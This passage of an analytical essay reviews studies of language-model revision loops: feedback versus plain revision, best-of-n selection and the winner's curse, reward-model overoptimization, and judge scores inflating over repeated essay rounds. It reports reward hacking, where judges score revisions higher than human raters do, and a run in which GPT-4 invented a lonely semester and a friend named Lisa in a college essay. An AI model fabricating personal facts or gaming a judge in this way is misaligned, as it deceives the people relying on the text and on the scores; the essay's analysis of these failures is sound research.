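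| Revision | Win rate against the initial summary | Main point fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | 59.4% (±2.1) | 30.8% (±2.1) |
| With human feedback | 63.9% (±2.0) | 49.6% (±2.2) |
| With human feedback, best of five | 69.1% (±1.9) | 57.4% (±2.2) |

Revision from a plain instruction, without feedback, had a win rate against the first draft 9.4 points above an even split, and feedback added another 4.5 points. Scheurer and colleagues were surprised by how well the plain instruction worked. If the only comparison had been between the first draft and the revision made with feedback, all 13.9 points would have seemed to come from the feedback, though the model could gain about two thirds of them without it.

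The 4.5-point difference is uncertain. Its standard error would be 2.9 points if the two win rates were independent. The actual standard error should be somewhat smaller because all the methods summarised the same posts, but the difference is still not a clear win for feedback on its own.

Feedback did much more to fix the flaw it named than to improve overall preference. It raised the share of summaries with the main flaw fixed by almost 19 percentage points, far more than chance would explain, but changed the win rate by less than a quarter as much. Perhaps the evaluators and the annotator cared about different things, or perhaps the reviser fixed the named flaw and neglected the rest of the summary. We can't tell which from the published figures. Either way, counting how many critiques a reviser acts on will overstate how much readers gain.

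Direct revisions, made without the human comment, still fixed its main point 31% of the time, presumably because some flaws, such as a missing key fact, are obvious on a second look. Revisions made with the comment fixed that point only half the time. Summaries that people wrote from scratch addressed it in 74% of cases, but this benchmark is less impressive than it sounds because the same person wrote both the summary and the comment.

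A smaller study by the same group had found a much wider gap. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used 100 posts and wrote the feedback themselves. The selected revisions incorporated at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for direct revisions. The researchers' comments often described what the summary should contain, which a reviser can almost copy into the text. The comments from hired annotators in the larger study were more varied. The 2022 study also found that revising helped more when the initial summary was worse.

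The increase from 63.9% to 69.1% comes from picking one revision out of five. The direct revisions had no such selection step, so the gap between 59.4% and 69.1% combines the effect of the feedback with the effect of having a judge pick from five attempts.

Scheurer and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on 5,000 of the selected revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% when GPT-3 was trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% when it was trained on the initial summaries. When a separate reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, the figure rose to 50.8%.

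### Several critiques or several rewrites

People wrote the feedback in the Reddit experiment, so it was probably better than a model of that period would have written. Saunders and colleagues tested revisions based on the model's own critiques. They also allowed direct revision several attempts, which the Reddit experiment had not done.

Their model could spend its attempts in different ways:

- It could write several critiques of a summary, keep the one with the highest helpfulness score (its own estimate that the critique is valid and useful) and revise the summary once with that critique.
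- It could write several direct revisions and keep the one with the lowest critiqueability score, its estimate that a text contains flaws.
- It could ignore the draft, write eight new summaries and keep the one with the lowest critiqueability score.

After a revision, the model compared the critiqueability scores of the old and new versions and could keep the old one. This helps prevent a worse revision from replacing a good draft.

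Saunders and colleagues measured each method by its win rate against the original summary. Their results were noisy, and they report them only in charts. Critique-based revisions seemed to beat single direct revisions, but only when the model had written several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Choosing from a larger number helped more. Using the first critique the model wrote gave no clear advantage over revising without one.

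Saunders and colleagues then gave the direct revisions several attempts as well. The best of eight direct revisions was at least as good as a revision based on a selected critique, and possibly better. Eight new summaries, which take roughly as much computation as the critique method, were also competitive with it. The researchers found this mildly surprising, since a revision has to start from the existing draft, even a poor one, while a new summary does not. They speculate that, with enough computation, it would be best to combine new drafts with repeated revisions.

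So the extra attempts helped about as much as the critiques. This also makes the 69.1% in the Reddit experiment weaker evidence for feedback, because using a reasonable judge to choose among five direct revisions might have come close to it. Nobody tested this, and the human comments in that experiment may have been good enough to still produce better results.

Saunders and colleagues' small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision, and when they couldn't keep the old version, they did exceptionally badly with critiques. Madaan and colleagues saw similar problems with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023. It wrote reasonable first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the right format. Even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, it tended to repeat its old answer or invent a conversation. On mathematics problems, having ChatGPT give feedback on Vicuna's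 drafts and revise them raised accuracy from 24% to 41%. But ChatGPT could solve about 75% of these problems by itself, so it would have been better to give it the problems directly.

### Revising or answering again

On Reddit summaries, a plain instruction to improve the text helped more than the feedback did. It would be useful to know whether a model given such an instruction looks for errors in the draft and repairs them, or in effect answers the question again with the old answer in view.

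In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities with a control that most revision studies lack. Models answered a question, then saw it again with their first answer and its short explanation. In the control condition, they answered the question again without seeing their first answer. The experiment tested direct revision, without a written critique.

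The model did three tasks. In the first, a mathematics task, it had to pick which of four explanations matched a given answer. In the second, it answered questions about the order of events in a text. In the third, it read a film review and guessed the rating from 1 to 10 that came with it. The table gives averages over ten runs. The film rating results are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

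| Model | Mathematics: fresh answer → revision | Order of events: fresh answer → revision | Film rating error: fresh answer → revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% → 74.2% | 47.1% → 47.5% | 1.75 → 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7% → 76.2% | 49.4% → 49.0% | 1.97 → 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 80.9% | 53.0% → 54.8% | 1.59 → 2.05 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% → 79.2% | 52.6% → 52.8% | 1.74 → 2.01 |
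| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% → 95.4% | 54.0% → 53.6% | 1.81 → 1.96 |

Seeing the old answer made almost no difference on the first two tasks. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores changed by a statistically significant amount, falling 2.0 points in mathematics and rising 1.8 on the order of events. (Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly, but their table of tests includes this gain.) On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse after seeing their first answer.

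These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern on the mathematics task, with its score falling from 84.2% on its first answer to 83.1% on its second. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4%.

Human annotators went through the same two steps and improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% in mathematics and from 38% to 40% on questions about the order of events, and their squared error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. Some of this gain may come from seeing the question twice, because only the models had a control condition that removed that effect.

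Part of the damage on film ratings came from the prompt. It presented the first answer as another annotator's for the model to agree or disagree with, which invites disagreement. With a neutral instruction to change the rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less often, and the damage shrank but did not disappear. Many developers' revision prompts also imply that something needs improving, so they could cause similar damage.

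Tao and colleagues explain the flat results with an argument from information theory. A model produces its first answer $\hat{y}$ from the question $x$ alone, so the answer cannot contain any information about the correct answer $y^*$ that the question doesn't already contain. If $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the correct answer, then

$$H(y^* \mid x, \hat{y}) = H(y^* \mid x)$$

They conclude that revision without outside information cannot get the model closer to the truth. The equation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. It would follow for a reader who had already worked out everything the question implies, but real readers haven't. Someone who checks a long sum gets no new information in this sense and can still find mistakes. The human annotators had no outside information either, and they improved. The experiment does establish that these models got nothing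 useful out of the second look on these tasks.

In mathematics, the models changed their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they had some idea which were wrong. Accuracy can still fail to improve. Suppose that a model gets 80% of the questions right, and then changes 12% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. It loses 2.4 points by changing right answers. If a third of the changed wrong answers become correct, it gains only 0.8 points. To improve, a model with few errors has to be very selective about what it changes.

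Tao and colleagues told the models whether each mathematics answer was right or wrong, but not why, to test whether they could correct an error once they knew about it. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would correct a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, while Llama and Mistral Large corrected only 17%. Accuracy still rose for all five models, largely because they kept at least 97% of their right answers, and the weaker models benefited mainly from knowing which answers to keep.

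The results don't apply directly to the Reddit summaries, where direct revision did help. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong as a whole, while a reviser can keep most of a summary and add the one missing fact. Readers can also prefer a revised summary because it is clearer, even if the model has learned nothing new about the post. But the Reddit experiment didn't include fresh summaries, so the 59.4% for direct revision could include some cases in which the model simply wrote a new summary that happened to be better.

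### Complete and correct feedback

A critique that consists only of the word "wrong" is a poor one. At the other extreme, a critique could accurately list every remaining flaw. If revisers still failed with such a critique, better critics would be of limited use.

An early test in the 2023 Reddit study suggested that models would often fail to make the specific changes requested. Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three particular ones. The largest model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time.

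*EXACT FEEDBACK IS NOT CONTROL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of 19 models, including some of the strongest of mid-2026, on tasks that a computer program can check completely. Exact-length tasks require a text that has a given number of words and includes certain phrases. Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes in particular positions or at the ends of sentences. Compositional tasks combine a required number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on the length of each sentence.

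After each version, the program reports every requirement the text still violates. For length, it gives the current count, the target and the number of words to add or cut. The model can revise up to eight times, and succeeds if any version meets all the requirements. Each type had 480 cases. The table shows the success rates of 8 of the 19 models.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
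|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 10.4 | 26.3 | 62.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two best models were nearly perfect when given exact feedback. Despite the paper's title, exact feedback came very close to control for these models, at least on requirements like these. If such a model revises poorly in an ordinary loop, the critique is the first thing to suspect.

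Among models below the top, size predicted performance poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, did better than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts in 240 of the length cases, to rule out that Llama had started from better ones. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM itself in 8.3%. Llama led by more than 40 percentage points in all six such comparisons.

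They also tested single requests, asking each model to lengthen or shorten a fixed text by a certain number of words and counting the actual change. Each model showed its own pattern, which recurred on new texts. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words and add too few. A related model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 more.

In most failed attempts, the model produced an exact copy of one of its earlier versions, even though it had already received the program's feedback on what was wrong with that version. This happened in 85% of the length failures, 79% of the lexical failures and 90% of the compositional failures. Attempts that included a repeat by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later.

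The model may repeat earlier versions because they stay in the prompt, as they do in Self-Refine. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took attempts on the length tasks that had started to repeat and deleted the earlier conversation, keeping only the current text and its feedback. This raised the chance that the next revision would be a new text by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. But final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

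No people rated these texts. A paragraph of exactly 60 words passes even if it reads badly, and a model might reach the target by adding filler. The comparisons also vary the model, the request and the history, but always include feedback. They therefore show how well a model can follow a perfect critique, but not how much better it revises with one than without.

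## Choosing which revision to keep

In the Reddit experiment, picking one revision out of five raised the win rate by about five points with no change in the feedback. A reviser's outputs for the same text vary in quality, so a system can gain a lot by choosing well among them. One common rule, best-of-n selection, keeps the revision that the judge scores highest. Another, an acceptance rule, keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the draft or, as in Refine-n-Judge, if the judge prefers it in a direct comparison.

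Both rules almost guarantee a higher score from the judge, even if the judge is fair and doesn't favour its own writing. The highest-scoring of several revisions is usually one of the better ones, but it is also likely to be one the judge happened to overrate. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to best-of-n selection.

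### Best of five

Suppose a reviser writes five revisions. Their human scores $H$ and judge-only parts $B$, both measured from the average revision, vary independently, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score $J = H + B$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

The highest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen revision has an expected $J$ of $1.16 \times 1.41 = 1.64$. Since $H$ and $B$ are independent and have equal variance, each contributes half of that, or 0.82.

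Selecting revisions with a judge that agreed perfectly with the raters would have raised $H$ by 1.16 points. Selecting with the noisy judge achieves 71% of that gain, so it is worth doing here. But a developer who uses the same scores to choose the revision and to measure the improvement will report a gain twice as large as the real one.

Scoring the winner a second time helps if $B$ is random variation from one call to the next, because the new score will average 0.82, the true gain. If $B$ comes from a stable bias, such as one toward ornate words, the second score will repeat the error. Averaging scores from several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. Human ratings have the same problem if one person picks the best of five and the developer reports that person's rating, so the final evaluation needs fresh ratings.

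An acceptance rule has much the same effect with two texts. Suppose the draft and one revision come from the distributions above, so the revision is on average no better than the draft. The judge accepts half of the revisions. The accepted ones beat their drafts by an average of 1.60 points on $J$ but only 0.80 on $H$, and a quarter of them are worse than their drafts on $H$. Narrow wins are the least reliable. A revision that leads by half a point on $J$ is better on $H$ 60% of the time, compared with 93% for one that leads by three points.

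Suppose the reviser only rewords the draft, so that $H$ never changes and $B$ is a new random draw each time. The rule still raises $J$ by an average of 0.56 points per draft, because it keeps only the rewordings that happen to score higher.

### When the judge's errors are larger or opposed to quality

For normal distributions there is a general formula. Let $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the two parts, $\rho$ their correlation, and $m_n$ the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty). The chosen revision's expected scores, again measured from the average revision, are

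$$E[J] = m_n\,\sigma_J, \qquad E[H] = m_n\,\frac{\sigma_H^2+\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_B}{\sigma_J}, \qquad \sigma_J=\sqrt{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_B^2+2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_B}$$

and the expected $B$ is the difference. With n = 5 and $\sigma_H = 1$, this gives:

| Judge-only part | Gain in J | Gain in H | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect judge) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| $\sigma_B = 1$, independent of H | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
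| $\sigma_B = 2$, independent of H | 2.60 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| $\sigma_B = 2$, correlation −0.5 | 2.01 | 0 | 2.01 |
| $\sigma_B = 2$, correlation −0.8 | 1.56 | −0.52 | 2.08 |

In the second and third rows, doubling the spread of the judge's errors makes the apparent gain larger and the real gain smaller. A developer who compared two judges by how much selection raised the scores they gave would pick the worse judge.

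A negative correlation means the judge tends to overrate the revisions that raters like least, as with the invented castle in the Minecraft summary. The human gain reaches zero when $\rho\,\sigma_B = -\sigma_H$. Beyond that point, selection picks texts worse than a random revision, and adding candidates widens the gap.

If $B$ is independent of $H$ and both are normal, $H$ makes up the same share of the gain in $J$ for every n, so adding candidates never turns a gain in $H$ into a loss. That share can shrink as n grows if the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose a judge agrees perfectly with the raters except on one revision in a hundred, which it overrates by ten points. Choosing the best of five raises $H$ by 1.1 on average, and choosing the best of twenty raises it by 1.5. But a hundred revisions have a 63% chance of including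 at least one that the judge overrates, in which case the judge will almost certainly choose an overrated one. The average gain in $H$ drops back to 1.1, while the average gain in $J$ is over seven points.

If the error distribution is truly heavy-tailed, so that there is always some chance of a still larger error, the gain in $H$ eventually shrinks towards zero, because the selected candidate among a huge number is the one with the largest error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, to work out when more samples keep helping and when they lead to reward hacking, and includes datasets of both kinds.

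### How many candidates to compare

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves the output away from what the generator would ordinarily write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). Suppose a fraction $u$ of the generator's texts score lower than a particular text. Best-of-n selection makes that text $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, because the other $n-1$ candidates must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen texts:

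$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.81 for five candidates, 2.05 for twenty and 5.9 for a thousand. It depends only on the number of candidates, provided the judge always gives the same text the same score and there are no ties. Choosing with a bad judge therefore moves the output as far as choosing with a good one, but in a different direction.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how quality changes as n grows. The OpenAI researchers needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then selected the response with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score.

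The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning against the proxies also produced a rise and then a fall, at larger divergences.

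Independent normal errors can't explain the fall. Something else must be happening among the highest-scoring responses, such as heavy-tailed errors or a negative correlation. The experiment's obvious weakness is that no person rated the winners. It shows that a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's under strong selection, but the larger model also makes errors.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons. If $K$ is the divergence allowed and $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the true gain can't exceed

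$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

For n = 5, the divergence part of this bound is $1.27\sigma$, slightly above the 1.16 that a perfect judge achieves in the worked example. The other part limits what any amount of selection can achieve with a given amount of data, and going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted well ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). This test again used one model in place of people. The result applies most directly to reward models trained on comparisons, since a general chat model with a judging prompt has no obvious $M$.

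Mathematics problems need no gold model because they have an answer key. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose and then fell as standard best-of-n selection drew on more samples. Accuracy kept improving under the paper's more cautious selection rule, which is based on pessimism about uncertain rewards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the point at which true quality peaks the "hacking threshold" and proposes tuning n to stay near it. For writing, that would mean collecting human ratings at several values of n, because the judge's own score doesn't show where quality peaks.

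### Choosing the longest summary

Revision systems usually compare far fewer candidates than these experiments did, and for them it matters more whether the judge chooses well at all. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested this by having several methods each pick one of the five revisions of a Reddit summary. They then used human evaluators' rankings to calculate each method's win rate against a random pick.

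| Method of choosing | Win rate against a random pick |
|---|---|
| Longest revision | 65.0% (±2.7) |
| Reward model based on OPT-13B | 63.3% (±2.7) |
| Reward model based on GPT-3 | 61.8% (±2.9) |
| Model judge, average of five prompts | 56.0% (±3.0) |
| Revision most similar in meaning to the feedback | 48.3% (±3.0) |

The model judge picked the revisions in the main experiment. Its advantage over a random pick is only two standard errors. When it used single prompts instead of the average across prompts, its win rate ranged from 50% to 58%, a spread that could easily be noise. Choosing the 58% prompt and reporting its win rate would be another case of the winner's curse.

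The two reward models had learned from 5,000 human comparisons of summaries. They predicted the human choice 73% to 74% of the time on new pairs of ordinary summaries, but they did no better than counting words when choosing among revisions.

The evaluators may have preferred longer summaries because they really were better, rather than because length misled them. The initial summaries averaged 29 tokens, while those that annotators wrote as ideal averaged 41. About 77% of the human feedback concerned coverage, meaning missing important information, compared with 16% for accuracy. A reviser has to add information to address feedback about coverage. The evaluators' instructions also gave more weight to criteria near the top of their list, which put capturing the essence of the post first and conciseness fifth.

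A 48-token limit also kept the longest revision from rambling. Without a limit, the same rule would favour whichever revision had the most padding.

So length is a confound here. It goes along with quality, and the experiment can't show which of the two a rater or judge is responding to. Separating them would require comparing revisions of equal length, or padding a summary and checking whether its score rises. A judge's preference for length counts towards $B$ only where it goes beyond what the raters want. If readers want the missing facts, a judge that favours longer summaries will often choose correctly, but it may keep favouring length once a summary includes all the facts.

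### What professional writers change

For literary prose, length may well indicate the opposite. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, had written the paragraphs, which averaged about 200 words.

The writers made 8,035 edits and labelled each with the problem it fixed. The most common problems were awkward word choice (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%). The rest were purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses. The writers found similar proportions of each problem in all three models' text. The word "unspoken", one sign of the models' shared style, occurred in about 15% of their paragraphs.

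Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. The writers cut substantial passages more than twice as often as they added them, though they did add material when a paragraph lacked detail. A judge that favours fuller, more elaborate writing would tend to undo this kind of editing.

There was no single correct revision. Three writers edited the same description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to say that the numbers stared back, another replaced it with a new image, and the third deleted it. On the 50 paragraphs that all three edited, one writer averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two about 6 each. Writers also judged the starting quality differently. One of the 18 writers gave the unedited paragraphs a median score of 7 out of 10, and another gave them a median of 2.

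Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of a paragraph without knowing where each came from: the unedited original, another writer's edit and a model's edit. The model that wrote the paragraph also edited it, picking out problem passages and rewriting them with examples of the writers' edits as a guide. The writers were told to ignore length. In 600 rankings, the writers' edits had an average rank of about 1.5, the model's edits 2.0 and the unedited paragraphs 2.5.

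The model rewrote passages that a writer had picked out in half of the comparisons and passages it had found itself in the other half. Its edits had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases. Finding the weak passages apparently didn't limit the model on these paragraphs, although it did in the experiments with mathematics and checklists. The model simplified purple prose well but mostly failed to supply specific detail.

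### A reward model trained on writers' edits

In a follow-up, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used these rankings to test judges. Each judge saw two versions of a paragraph and had to say which was better. A coin flip would agree with the writers half the time. The general-purpose models, from 2024 and early 2025, did worse than that:

| Judge | Agreement with the writers |
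|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2% |
| o1 | 39.8% |
| o3 | 41.4% |
| Reward model trained on writers' edits | 72.6% |

These judges disagreed with the writers more often than they agreed, as in the last row of the worked table. Using one of them to choose revisions would have been worse than choosing at random, no matter how much the judge's score rose. Giving GPT-4o five examples helped only slightly (40.3%).

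The successful judge was a fairly small model trained on about 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, along with the writers' quality ratings. Its training data came from the same project as the test, so part of its lead may come from having learned this group's taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore also tested it on new material.

The experiment started with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, half by GPT-4o and half by Llama 3.1 70B. Models trained on writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each draft. The system discarded any revision that scored below the draft and kept the highest-scoring one. Nine experienced writers then ranked the draft, the selected revision and a randomly chosen revision, with three writers judging each set.

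| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| Draft | 2.26 |

An average rank of 1.58 among three means the chosen revision beat each of the others about 71% of the time. The random revision seems to have come from those that passed the acceptance rule, and the writers ranked it only a little above the draft. Keeping the top scorer therefore helped much more than just rejecting low-scoring revisions.

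Chakrabarty and colleagues summarise the study by saying experts preferred the reward model's selections 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. Elsewhere they describe the same figures as agreement between experts and the reward model, which is probably the better reading. On that reading, the 66% also covers comparisons between the draft and the random revision, so it isn't the win rate of the selected revision over the draft.

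An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A rule that keeps any revision with a higher score will therefore keep many that are no better. Requiring a lead of at least one point would make the accepted revisions more reliable, but it would also reject some real improvements.

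The score was also sensitive to small changes. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. A revision with two good edits would usually score less than half a point above the original, and a gap that small is a poor guide to which version to keep.

Length doesn't explain these results in the way it might for the Reddit summaries. In the example the paper prints in full, the selected revision is the shortest of the three versions and scores 6.84, compared with 4.43 for a random revision and 3.30 for the draft. The nine writers ranked the selected revisions first on average in all three kinds of writing, most clearly in fiction, which made up most of the reward model's training data. But the study didn't compare the judge with a simple rule, such as keeping the shortest of the 20 revisions, so it is unclear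 how much of the judge's success choosing by length could have matched.

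## Judge scores and human scores over repeated rounds

When a loop repeats, each revision becomes the next draft, so a change that only the judge likes can stay in the text and lead to more changes like it. In their essay experiment, Pan and colleagues tracked this over five rounds and had people rate the essays from every round.

### Five rounds of essay editing

The experiment started from 23 personal essays for college applications, collected in 2019, when language models were unlikely to have helped write them. The judge and reviser were two instances of the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with different prompts. The loop always ran for five rounds. The prompts required the judge to make suggestions even if the essay was good, and the reviser to make real edits.

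Each role saw either one or three previous rounds of the conversation, which makes four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, there were 92 runs per model. The 23 raters didn't see the conversation, and none rated two essays from the same run. But each rated roughly 120 essays, so they must have seen versions of the same stories from other runs.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score the essays without the conversation in its context. This "offline" judge did not influence the revisions, so it was in much the same position as the human raters.

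With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the raters' and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Both kept improving only on conventions (grammar and punctuation). On the other rubric items, the human scores either levelled off after one revision or dropped in the last few rounds. So most of the later rise in $J$ came from the judge-only part, $B$.

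The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores were higher than the raters' in the middle rounds, but the human scores were rising again by the end. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### What happened to two of the essays

The paper prints one run for each model. The GPT-3.5 run begins with a student whose school choral speaking team doesn't turn up for practice. The student wins the team over by having lunch with them, and ends with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge gave these marks:

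| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 29 |
| Revision 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 38 |
| Revision 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 43 |
| Revision 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 40 |
| Revision 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 43 |
| Revision 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 40 |

Revision 3 repeats revision 2 word for word, despite the instruction not to copy, yet the judge scored it three points lower. Given that difference between identical essays, the five-point gain from revision 1 to revision 2 looks like weak evidence of improvement. The judge's comment on revision 3 also begins with its entire comment on revision 2.

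After the first revision, the judge's feedback was to deepen the reflection, and the reviser began adding sentences about leadership to the end. Later feedback was to add details of how the student had inspired the team, but the reviser added more reflection instead and cut the joke. The ending of the last version explains the lesson several times.

GPT-4's run begins with a short, general essay on happiness. After feedback to add personal anecdotes, the reviser made up a lonely semester in college. After feedback to add more, it made up a cheerful best friend called Lisa who works as a lawyer. The judge's next five scores were all 10. In a real application, these stories would be false statements about the applicant. The human raters saw one version at a time and could not know that the stories were made up, so the stories may account for some of the rise in GPT-4's human scores.

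In these runs, the judge and the raters also had slightly different instructions. The judge scored originality, which isn't a separate item in the printed rubric, and was prompted to hold the essay to the standard of a college student. Neither difference would obviously make the gap grow from round to round.

### Shared taste or shared conversation

With GPT-3.5, most of the inflation in the in-loop judge's scores seems to come from having the conversation in its context. The offline judge was the same model without that conversation, and its scores stayed close to the raters'. Pan and colleagues think the judge and the reviser take the same shortcuts because they are the same model. For example, the reviser might add ornate wording and the judge might score it as good style. But a shared shortcut of this kind should have inflated the offline scores too.

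Seeing the earlier conversation could lead a judge to score a revision higher because it follows the judge's own requests. The judge may also expect each revision to be better than the last. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system where one model writes market research reports and another reviews them, raises this second possibility about its own rising scores. A model that compared two versions without knowing which came first still preferred the later one, so expectation can't fully explain the rise. No human raters repeated the blind comparison.

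But the conversation's influence on the judge doesn't explain the differences between the four settings. The gap was clear when the judge and reviser saw the same number of past rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even when the judge saw three rounds and the reviser saw one. If reading the history were enough to mislead the judge, the gap should have been clear in that setting too.

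The paper's fuller hypothesis combines the two ideas. As the conversation grows, the instructions separating the two roles make up less of each prompt, so two copies of one model reading the same conversation may misread the rubric in the same way. A reviser with a different view of the conversation wouldn't share the judge's particular misreading, so its edits would exploit that error less.

| Result with GPT-3.5 | Same model, same taste | Judge swayed by the conversation | Same model reading the same conversation |
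|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's scores rise above the raters' | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it |
| The offline judge stays close to the raters | Doesn't | Explains it | Explains it |
| The gap is clear only when both see the same number of rounds | Doesn't | Doesn't | Explains it |
| The raters' scores fall in the last round | Explains it | Doesn't | Explains it |

The combined explanation fits every row, and Pan and colleagues chose the four settings to test it. But they never paired two different models, so we don't know whether the "same model" part is needed. The last row also has a simpler explanation: the reviser had to keep editing whether or not the essay needed it, and unnecessary edits will eventually do some damage.

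### How much 23 essays can show

The evidence for shared context is weaker than it looks in the table. A gap that is significant in one setting and not in another may still be the same size in both, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference between settings. If the true gap were twice its standard error in all four settings, each setting would have about an even chance of reaching significance, and the exact pattern in the paper would occur by chance about one time in sixteen.

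The fall in human scores is also hard to estimate precisely. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (the figure invented earlier), rater disagreement alone gives the average change over 23 essays a standard error of about 0.26. A half-point fall in one setting would be only about two standard errors. Combining the four settings makes the estimate more precise, although they all start from the same 23 essays.

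The task is also narrow. Personal essays depend on voice, and the model was rewriting a person's prose, whereas most revision loops start from a model's draft. Some of what the raters disliked could be the model's general style. I expect a loop that revises factual summaries to behave differently, because an added fact can help a reader more than a third paragraph about leadership does.

### Earlier scores and repeated reviews

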